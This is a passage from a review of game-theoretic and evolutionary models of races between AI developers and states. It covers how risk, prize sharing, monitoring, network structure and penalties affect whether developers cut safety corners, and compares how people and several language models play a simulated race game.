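| 77% | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 100% | High (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a state that thinks losing control is five times as bad as winning is good might pause or race, depending on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks losing control is ten times as bad, it pauses whatever it expects. A smaller prize share lowers both cutoffs. More noise also lowers them, because cutting corners then does less to secure victory.

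When one state has a lead, the two states may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, the winner takes all and C is 2. The leader then pauses regardless of what the follower does, but the follower races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. When C exceeds about 3.6, the follower pauses too.

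The model's assumptions favor a moratorium. One of the two states always ends up with superintelligence, and if both pause, it still does so safely and without delay. A pause in the model is therefore closer to a careful race than to a halt. Roussel and colleagues describe the noise as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations it affects only who wins.

They also argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, polls and summits since 2023. These show concern, but we can infer little from them about whether any government puts C above 1.6, let alone 8.9.

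### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the paper's model, either of two actors can deploy AGI first. As an illustration, suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster causes each actor a loss of 10. If the winner takes all, an actor that deploys an AI worth V expects a payoff of 0.8V − 3, while one that lets its rival deploy first expects −2, so going first is better if V is more than 1.25.

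The cost of the disaster does not affect this figure, because both actors bear it whoever deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Yet deployment is not profitable for the actor that deploys until the AI is worth 3.75, and not worthwhile for both actors together until it is worth 6.25. When the AI is worth between 1.25 and 3.75, actors deploy even though they expect to lose. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and a costlier disaster makes it larger.

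But Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither actor deploys. If the AI is worth 2, going first yields −1.4 and going second yields −2, but if both wait, each gets 0. An actor will therefore go first if it expects its rival to deploy, and wait if it expects its rival to wait. At this value, the game has two equilibria, as in the game of care and speed. Tan could reply that waiting would not last, because once the AI was worth more than 3.75, each actor would gain by deploying and would want to move just before the other. His result is therefore strongest if the value of AI is rising quickly while its safety is not.

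He treats the prize share as a policy variable and calculates how equal it has to be for actors to wait until deployment is worthwhile for both. If S is the follower's share of the gain, π the probability that the AI is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each actor and I the cost of deployment, the follower needs at least

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, S is 0.4, so the winner can keep 60 percent of the prize. If a disaster cost 100 instead of 10, the winner could keep only 51 percent. In the game of care and speed, by contrast, a costlier disaster made care possible at a higher prize share. The results differ because Tan wants to eliminate racing, which requires a nearly equal split in both models, whereas making care possible requires much less sharing.

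Another option is for the deploying actor to post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To make the actor wait long enough, the collateral would have to be twice the loss each actor would suffer in the disaster. Nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, as Tan accepts, but it could be a realistic target for accidents that society survives.

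The race gets worse when actors believe their own AI is safer than their rival's. An actor that thinks its AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent will see a higher risk of disaster in going second. With the same costs as before, the actor would do as well by deploying a worthless AI as by letting the rival go first. The actors who most fear a disaster may therefore be the quickest to deploy.

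Much of the disagreement among these models comes down to whether one actor can reduce the danger by holding back.

| Model | Effect of one actor holding back | Equilibria when the danger is great enough |
|---|---|---|
| Game of care and speed | None, because the fast rival wins | Care and racing |
| Tan | None, because the rival deploys | Early deployment, or waiting while deployment would lose money |
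| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stops | Ends the danger if the rival notices and follows | Stopping, or racing forever if news is slow or trust is low |
| Fudenberg and Koh, variable speeds | Lowers the danger if the actor is ahead | Pacing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Lowers the danger, because a cautious actor sometimes wins | Pausing |

A government that is clearly ahead, and whose own systems are the main source of danger, resembles the last two rows. One that is level with a determined rival is closer to the first two. Making that government more afraid of a disaster may not change what it does unless it also comes to expect restraint from its rival.

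### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that when rivals are hostile enough, a race becomes more dangerous if they know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues attribute this result to the assumption that any performance advantage, however small, guarantees victory. In their own model, a larger advantage raises the chance of winning, and they vary how decisive a small advantage is.

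Making developers' capabilities public has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn they are far apart cut fewer corners, since doing so would hardly change who wins, while those who learn they are close cut more. If a small lead is decisive, the second effect is stronger and secrecy is safer. In less decisive races, the first is stronger and publicity is often safer, because developers who don't know where they stand keep taking risks just in case. Whether governments should publish the results of capability tests therefore depends partly on how much a lead of a few months is worth.

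Emery and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters, because losers tend to be the less capable actors, who take the fewest precautions, and because each actor relies on the others to keep everyone safe.

Tan expects the effect of monitoring to change during the race. Early on, proof that the rival is years from AGI lets the leader take its time. Near the end, the follower learns from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing, so that a follower that expects defeat has less to lose.

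### More firms, and two governments

The number of firms also affects how dangerous the race is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of disaster if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

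Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A limit on computing power could therefore make one industry safer and another more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some policies helpful in some circumstances, including mergers and a cautious publicly run developer. Mergers would conflict with the measures Korinek and Vipra propose to keep the model market open. Having fewer developers may make the race safer but the market more concentrated afterwards, so judging a policy by only one of these effects will make it look better than it is.

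Countries face the same basic problem. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and assumes that one of the countries is certain to produce AGI first. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived cost of acceleration, both accelerate. If the cost is higher, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate. Similarly, in the game of care and speed, making care possible does not rule out racing.

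Root also lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries choose sabotage. Mutual sabotage could keep them level, so a balance of power would not show that they had avoided a damaging contest.

Root then adds the prospect of powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, since *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that the threat of future racing sustains pacing. Repetition helps only if a country that loses one round can still punish its rival in the next, and a breakthrough weapon could take that ability away. In Root's model, only the shared risks mentioned in the first section, which accumulate for both countries, make cooperation more likely.

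## Populations of developers that copy what succeeds

The games in the previous section assume that developers can work out what their rivals will do. Evolutionary models assume only that developers can see who is doing well and copy them. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use this approach to study when a population of AI developers ends up working safely. In this section, an outcome is balanced if rivals share the prize of a race, and winner-take-all if one of them gets all of it.

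### The race

Developers race in pairs. In every round, each of them either follows safety precautions or ignores them, and the first to complete the required work wins the prize. These are the inputs for a short race:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Rounds needed to finish when working safely | 100 |
| Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| Income per round, divided between the two in proportion to speed | 4 |
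| Cost of working safely, per round | 1 |
| Speed of unsafe work, compared with safe work | 1.5 |
| Chance that always working unsafely ends in disaster | Varied from 0 to 100% |
| Chance per round that unsafe work is found out | 50% |

A developer that is found out loses its income for that round. A disaster wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned but leaves its rival unharmed. If the developers finish together, they split the prize.

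The model scores developers by their average payoff per round. With a 60 percent chance of disaster, the inputs above give these payoffs:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Working safely | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Working unsafely | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Two safe developers each get half the prize, or 50 per round over 100 rounds, plus 1 in income after paying for safety. An unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds, so it earns 150 per round plus a little income if it beats a safe rival, but it keeps this only 40 percent of the time.

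### How copying works

The population has 100 developers, and each step of the model goes as follows:

1. Every developer's score is its average payoff from racing against the others.
2. One randomly chosen developer compares its score with that of another.
3. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's score minus its own and β measures how strongly scores influence the choice.
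4. Very rarely, a developer switches to a random strategy instead.

If half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, the safe ones average 26.2 and the unsafe ones 45.7. When β is 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one has an 88 percent chance of copying it, while an unsafe developer has a 12 percent chance of copying a safe one. If β were zero, both chances would be 50 percent.

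Once all developers behave the same way, only a random switch can change the population. With these payoffs, one developer that switches to unsafe work in a safe population has about a 64 percent chance of eventually converting the other 99. One that switches to safe work in an unsafe population has practically no chance of converting the rest. The population therefore spends nearly all its time working unsafely, with each developer earning 30.6 per round, although each would earn 51 if all worked safely.

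It isn't clear how well copying describes AI developers. Copying requires many similar races, so that developers can see which strategy succeeds, but a race to AGI might happen only once. Nobody has measured β for AI companies, though *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits a related model to people's choices in a laboratory race.

### Three regions

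In a short race, the prize matters so much more than the income per round that two formulas are enough to predict the outcome. Let p be the chance of disaster and s the speed of unsafe work. Safe work prevails if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

and unsafe work gives developers a higher average payoff than safe work if

p < 1 − 1/s

When s is 1.5, these limits are 78 and 33 percent. Developers choose safe work above 78 percent and unsafe work below 33 percent, and in both cases they are better off for it. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where developers choose unsafe work but would all be better off working safely.

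The next table uses the full payoffs instead of the approximate formulas. Its last column gives the share of developers that must be safe before the rest have a reason to be safe too.

| Chance of disaster | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe | Payoff of a lone unsafe developer | Share of safe developers needed for safety to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61 | 121 | Safety never spreads |
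| 60% | 51 | 31 | 60 | Safety never spreads |
| 70% | 51 | 23 | 45 | 79% |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 | 14% |

The third and fourth rows have two stable states, all safe and all unsafe, like the game of care and speed in the previous section. The share of safe developers needed for safe work to spread falls to one half at roughly the 78 percent limit. The dilemma zone therefore contains two different problems. At a 70 percent chance of disaster, a regulator could stop enforcing the rule once it had got four fifths of developers to work safely. At 60 percent, it would have to keep enforcing the rule, because a lone unsafe developer always earns more than its safe rivals.

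A rule that forced everyone to work safely would raise the average payoff from 31 to 51 when the chance of disaster is 60 percent, but lower it from 61 to 51 when the chance is 20 percent. At 90 percent, it would usually change nothing. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know the risk before they intervene. They also point out that the effects of a new technology are hard to predict until it is widely used, so regulators may not learn the risk in time.

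The case against regulating low-risk races is weaker than it looks. Unsafe development can leave all developers better off only because the model averages payoffs per round, so finishing in two thirds of the time counts as earning 50% more. If the model counted payoffs per race, two unsafe developers would win the same prize as two safe ones but sometimes lose it in a disaster, and their only gain would be a small saving on safety costs. Speed has value if a developer that finishes can start another equally profitable race, or if society benefits from getting the technology sooner. But the model's measure of welfare includes only developers' payoffs, so it leaves out any harm a disaster does to the public.

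Han and colleagues test a version in which the disaster also takes some or all of the safe rival's earnings. In a short race, this doesn't change either limit, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings for the disaster to take.

The dilemma zone is wider when more developers compete. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. The lower limit stays at 33 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that splitting an industry among more firms can make a race more dangerous.

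### Short and long races

If the race takes a million rounds instead of 100, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the income of 4 per round matters far more. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round after paying for safety. If unsafe work is never detected, two unsafe developers each earn 2 per round unless a disaster occurs, so unsafe work is better for both when the risk of disaster is below 50 percent.

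Long races also give developers time to respond to each other. The model includes a conditional type that works safely in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. In a short race this type makes no difference, because an unsafe rival's head start in the first round is enough to win the prize. In a long race, an unsafe developer gains almost no advantage over a conditional one, which soon becomes unsafe too. Without detection, conditional developers prevail over unsafe ones if the chance of disaster is above 25 percent.

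Between 25 and 50 percent, the dilemma is therefore reversed, and developers choose safe work although they would earn more on average by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But this range depends on a questionable payoff. A conditional developer that meets an unsafe one works unsafely in every round after the first, yet the equations assign it no chance of disaster. If it faced the same chance as its rival, the lower limit would rise to 50 percent and the range would disappear.

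The reversed dilemma is more robust when detection is likely. If unsafe work is detected half the time, developers who always work safely have the advantage over unsafe ones at every level of risk, even though unsafe work would still pay more on average when the risk is below 33 percent. It again matters whose payoffs count, because a regulator that encouraged risk-taking would raise developers' incomes, possibly at everyone else's expense.

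Detection has little effect in a short race. With a 60 percent chance of disaster, catching an unsafe winner in every round would lower its average payoff only from 61 to 60, because the developer loses the income but keeps the prize. A real regulator could ban the finished product or fine its developer an amount comparable to the prize. Without such a penalty, monitoring would be useful only in a long race.

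### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Developers might also police each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe developers who slow down an unsafe rival after its first unsafe round, for example by reporting it or refusing to share research. Punishing a rival also slows their own progress.

Suppose punishment lowers the unsafe rival's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher by only 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race. Punishers can then take over the population even when the chance of disaster is so low that unsafe work would be better for all. If punishing slows the punisher as much as its target, the punisher stops and the rival still wins, but after about 200 rounds instead of 67. That delay can be enough to make unsafe work unattractive. If punishment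 stops both developers completely, punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

However, punishers do not stay in control permanently. Once nobody works unsafely, safe developers who never punish do as well as punishers. Punishers can then become rarer by chance until unsafe work spreads again.

A developer can also reward a safe rival by speeding it up, which slows the helper down. Rewarders are always rare, because other safe developers accept the help without returning it, but they can still start a shift from unsafe to safe work. If the help adds 3 to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the helper's, rewarders can displace unsafe developers when the chance of disaster is above 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for ordinary safe developers. That would be an enormous amount of help, since a safe developer's normal speed is only 1. With smaller rewards, punishment is usually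 at least as effective, though rewards have the advantage of not suppressing unsafe work when the risk is low.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, try to get the benefits of punishment without knowing the risk. Before a race, two developers may each pledge to work safely, and only those who break a pledge are punished. A developer that refuses to pledge can work unsafely without penalty, but developers willing to pledge respond by working unsafely too, so refusing does not bring an easy win.

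When the chance of disaster is low, most developers refuse to pledge and take risks. At intermediate levels, those who pledge and punish cheats prevail. The arrangement adapts to the risk without anyone having to estimate it first, provided that punishment is strong enough to deter false pledges. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares this arrangement with punishing all unsafe work, which also reduces risk-taking in the dilemma zone but does so in the low-risk region too.

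The weakness is again that each developer considers only its own losses. Threatening to work unsafely if the other side refuses a safety pledge is useful when a disaster ruins only the careless developer. But if a disaster could harm everyone, carrying out the threat would double the number of dangerous projects.

### Unequal networks

In the basic model, every developer races against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about a thousand developers on a network, where each one races against and copies only those it is linked to. The results hardly change on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours. But on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many, unsafe work becomes much rarer in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks without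 disappearing.

This happens because a developer's score is its total from all its races, so a hub can score highly with a strategy that does badly in each race. In the short race with a 50 percent chance of disaster, a safe hub with 50 neighbours, half of them safe, scores 1,320 in total, or 26 per race. An unsafe developer with only two links can score at most 151, or 76 per race. It therefore copies the hub, although its own strategy can earn nearly three times as much per race.

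A hub's score also changes as its neighbours copy it. If all 50 neighbours of a safe hub copy it, its score rises to 2,550. An unsafe hub starts with up to 3,780 if all its neighbours are safe, but its score falls to about 1,910 once they copy it. This probably explains why hubs tend to end up safe in short races.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then force some developers to always work safely, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone, constraining a few of these hubs greatly reduces unsafe work in the rest of the population. In the low-risk region of a short race, the same intervention reduces unsafe work more gradually, so it does less harm if the regulator has misjudged the risk. Long races are more sensitive to the intervention, and constraining only the largest hub, 0.1 percent of the population, usually leads everyone to work safely, even when developers would earn more by taking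 risks.

This suggests that regulators should concentrate on a few central companies instead of supervising hundreds. But when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's score by its number of links, scale-free networks give almost the same results as the grid. The case for concentrating on central companies therefore depends on whether smaller developers copy the company with the largest total profit or the one with the best return per project. Investors who compare rates of return would push them to copy the one with the best return.

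Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest increasing the inequality of connections to ease the race, which is also in tension with keeping the industry balanced. An industry in which a few companies compete in every market and the rest in one or two is already fairly concentrated, and the network model assumes that structure from the start.

### Adding users and regulators

Newer models let users and regulators adapt as well. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to comply with the rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Users who know the regulators' reputation can make their trust depend on it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, who can choose to investigate developers, as a possible source of such information for users.

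*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust as checking less often. Users and developers interact repeatedly, and each check lowers the user's payoff. In the main example, a developer gains 4 per round when a user adopts its system, safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and each encounter lasts ten rounds.

A user who checks every round stops using an unsafe system after the first round. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round, against 3.5 for a safe one. If users never check, an unsafe developer averages 3.9, so unsafe work is the better choice. Trust is unstable because once most developers are safe, users save money by checking less, which gives developers a reason to become unsafe again.

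The result depends on the cost of checking. When checking costs little, the simulated developers all become safe, even though the penalty is only a fifth of the cost of safety. At a checking cost of 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternate. At a checking cost of 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and most users eventually abandon AI. If the penalty is above 0.5, a developer earns less from unsafe work than from safe work even if nobody checks. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful and penalties are below the cost of safety, the model can also settle with everyone using unsafe systems.

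Bashir and colleagues recommend both cheap monitoring and meaningful penalties, but their model doesn't include a race between developers. Each user deals with one developer at a time, so a developer doesn't lose customers to a faster or safer competitor.

Regulators that adapt can also create new problems. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulates firms that learn and copy each other. In the simulation, making rules machine-readable raises the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit from 37 to 41 percent.

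### Why these models cannot show concentration

The main limit of this work is that the models take the prize as given, so they show how developers behave when they expect a large prize, but not whether one would exist or who would end up with it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, although proprietary and open AI models might coexist by serving different needs. It also calls for models that include users' trust and schemes for sharing profits.

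In the basic model, balance follows from the assumptions. Developers have only two speeds, so once they all work safely or all work unsafely, every race is a tie and the rivals split the prize. One developer can take the whole prize only while some work safely and others don't. Winning also gives no advantage in later races, and developers never go bankrupt, merge or enter the market.

Small changes to these rules could produce any degree of concentration, even if every developer behaved the same way as before. Suppose ten developers all work safely and compete for one prize a year, with small random differences in speed deciding the winner. Each can expect to win about ten prizes over a century. If winning once made a developer permanently faster by more than those random differences, the first winner would win all hundred prizes.

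A model of concentration would have to let developers invest their winnings in faster research and let followers copy the leader's technology as well as its attitude to safety. These are the feedback and diffusion in Sytsma's equations. The model would also need users who choose between competing products, so that the size of the prize depended on how many developers survived. Developers would have to be able to fail, and new ones to enter.

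Adding these features would probably change the safety results too. A leader twice as fast as its rivals could work safely and still beat a rival that gained 50 percent in speed by cutting corners. As long as the leader's advantage lasted, cutting corners would bring that rival only a small cost saving and a risk of disaster.

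## When people and language models play the race

The evolutionary models rest on assumptions about how developers respond to danger and to each other. Researchers have checked such assumptions by having people, in 2024 and 2025, and then language models play a race between two companies. In this section, an outcome is balanced if rivals tie and share the prize, and winner-take-all if one finishes ahead and takes it. In the larger exercises described later, the prize is the most advanced AI.

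### The game

In every round, both companies choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Safe work moves a company forward one step and unsafe work one and a half. The choices also determine each company's payoff for the round:

| Own choice | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe work pays more whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there is a one-in-five chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company with more steps then wins 100, or each gets 50 if they are level. A winner or tied company may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability

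highest risk × (its unsafe rounds / all rounds)

The highest risk is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A losing company keeps its round payoffs, no matter how recklessly it worked.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, one unsafe round can win the whole prize. If Company A works unsafely in the first round and safely afterwards, while Company B always works safely, A earns 10.4 from the rounds and finishes half a step ahead. The prize brings A's total to 110.4, but A has a 6.7 percent chance of losing it all, so its expected payoff is 103. B gets 8.6. If B responds with one unsafe round of its own, the race ends level and each company can expect 56, slightly less than the 59 each would get if neither ever worked unsafely.

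When the highest risk is 90 percent, losing can be better than winning. If A works unsafely throughout and B copies it from the second round, B finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6. A wins 118.4 but has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping it, so it keeps 11.8 on average.

### What people did

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. The prize of 100 was worth £2.

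The next table compares their choices from the second round onwards with the predictions of a copying model like those in the previous section. The predictions assume that players strongly favour whatever earns more. They come from Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who reconstructed the model in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Highest risk | Expected payoff if both are always safe | Expected payoff if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, people |
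|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts that unsafe work collapses between the second and third rows, but people behaved the same in both. The researchers had registered this comparison before collecting data and expected people to act more safely at the higher risk. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played, though the researchers had expected them to.

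People were somewhat more reckless when the highest risk was 10 percent, but that version was added later and had a different mix of players. South Africans made up 69 percent of them, compared with 23 percent in the version where the highest risk was 60 percent. The effect of the risk level is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other differences.

The copying model fits people's behavior best when payoffs have little influence on which strategies they copy. In the previous section's formula, β measures how strongly scores influence copying, and the best-fitting value is 0.01, compared with 2 in the setting used for the predictions. With β at 0.01, a player who compares strategies copies one that earns 50 more per race only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if payoffs had no influence. If developers responded as weakly to payoffs,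 fines and prize sharing would work much less well than the evolutionary models suggest.

The rival's last move predicted people's choices better. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing unsafe work were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

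The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe work is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe work by about a third, but only when both players had just worked safely, and the result was barely statistically significant. When both had just worked unsafely, the estimated effect reversed, and the player who was ahead was more likely to take risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

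The £2 prize and the form of the danger do not closely resemble those in a race to AGI. A setback in this game ruins only the company that suffers it. People might be more or less cautious if their recklessness could also ruin their rival and everyone else.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models each play the game against a copy of itself, and compared 60 players per model with 340 of the people. They also sorted people into four loose groups. Cautious starters make a safe first choice, while aggressive starters make an unsafe one and then tend to copy their rival. Catch-up players respond more to their position in the race, and persisters tend to repeat their last choice. The table compares six of the models with people.

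| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Catch-up players | Persisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
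| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average and is the only model with players in all four groups. The other models are far more uniform than people. Claude Opus 5's average of 33 percent unsafe rounds is misleading because the model hardly ever mixes its choices. It works unsafely in almost every round when the highest risk is 10 percent and in almost none when it is 90 percent. It faced the three risk levels equally often, so the average implies that it was also safe at 60 percent.

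The choice of model can therefore decide what a simulation finds. Suppose a government simulates companies with a language model to learn whether making setbacks more likely would reduce unsafe work in a race. With Claude Opus 5, raising the highest risk of a setback from 10 to 90 percent would stop unsafe work almost completely. With Gemini 3 Flash, unsafe work would fall from 100 to 54 percent, and with GPT-5-nano it would stay between 12 and 15 percent. When people played the same game, it fell from 64 to 56 percent.

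Running more races between language models wouldn't correct the error in using them to represent people. A thousand races between copies of Claude Opus 5 would give a very precise estimate, but only of how Claude Opus 5 plays. Mixing several models would produce a wider range of behaviour, but the modeller would need human data to know how many of each to include.

Players that behave alike also bias a simulation towards balance. If two copies of a model always make the same choice, they advance at the same speed, tie and split the prize. A simulation built from such pairs would show a balanced outcome even if races between real rivals, who differ from each other, would usually have a winner.

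### Instructions and comprehension

Some simulations give each model a character, such as a cautious or a daring executive, to create variety. In Pham and colleagues' tests, moving from the most cautious to the most daring of six descriptions raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. When a simulated leader described as a gambler takes risks, the result mostly repeats the modeller's description.

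Harmless changes in how the game is presented can also affect a model's choices. Pham and colleagues presented the same game as eight different stories to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It never worked unsafely when the story was about technology, but did so in up to a third of its choices in other stories. In another test, its unsafe rate was 61 percent when it was shown the immediate consequences of each choice and 52 percent when it wasn't, although with 30 races per version that difference could be chance.

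The same small model had trouble following the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the state of the race from past moves only 37 percent of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17 percent of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison. Modellers should run it on whichever model will play, because a model can make a sensible-looking sequence of moves without correctly tracking who is ahead.

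Comparing language models with human players treats people as the standard, but volunteers playing for £2 are also stand-ins for company directors and heads of government. If companies eventually let AI agents make their decisions, simulations may need to predict the agents' behaviour rather than people's, and rivals that use the same model may really act alike. Even then, a test would have to use the instructions and information that the agents have at work.

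### Three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. With k safe companies out of N, the payoffs per round are

safe: 4/(k + 1.5(N − k)) − 1

unsafe: 6/(k + 1.5(N − k))

With two companies, these give the payoffs in the first table. But the total income stays at 4 however many companies share it, so safe work becomes unprofitable as more companies compete. If everyone works safely, each company earns 0.33 per round when there are three companies, earns nothing when there are four, and loses 0.2 when there are five. If behaviour changes as companies are added, the cause could therefore be lower income rather than stronger competition.

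Adding companies changed the models' behaviour little and in no consistent direction. GPT-5-nano chose to work unsafely 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84 to 87 percent of the time. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies. These results neither support nor refute the evolutionary models' prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

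The larger races also show that the effect of position is hard to study, because unsafe work makes a company faster and so tends to put the more reckless players in front. Without a character description, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent) than when it led (20 percent), as the theory of falling behind predicts. When Pham and colleagues described it as daring, it took more risks when it led (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent), probably because of this sorting. The same sorting affects the human data, in which winners had worked unsafely 16 percentage points more often than losers.

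### Strategies written by different models

A language model can also write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing a move each round. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into computer code.

The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, then evolved. At each step, a copy of one agent replaced another agent, and high scorers were more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. The table shows how often aggression took over in 500 runs. The populations started with four or eight aggressive agents, so if all attitudes did equally well, aggression would take over in 33 or 67 percent of runs, respectively. In the columns with errors, each move had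 a 10 percent chance of flipping.

| Model and prompt | Four aggressive | Four aggressive, with errors | Eight aggressive | Eight aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct request | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to revise its strategy | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct request | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, real-world story | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
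| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct request | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, real-world story | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |

Errors helped aggression in every row, presumably because an accidental defection can set off retaliation between agents that would otherwise have kept cooperating. Real rivals also misread each other, so a simulation in which everyone sees every move correctly may overstate how durable cooperation is.

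Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but the prompt matters at least as much. With eight aggressive agents and no errors, the four models' results for a direct request ranged from 12 to 36 percent. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies raised its result from 12 to 59 percent. The two Google models also differed. For a direct request with four aggressive agents, aggression took over in 14 percent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

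Because each model coded its own strategies, a difference between developers could also reflect programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removes this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for models from four Chinese laboratories. In runs with a direct request, four aggressive agents and no errors, aggression took over 1 percent of the time for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The four Chinese models averaged 5 percent, the same as the four American models. Because results varied among the Chinese models, a simulation that uses one of them to represent "China" would represent only one laboratory.

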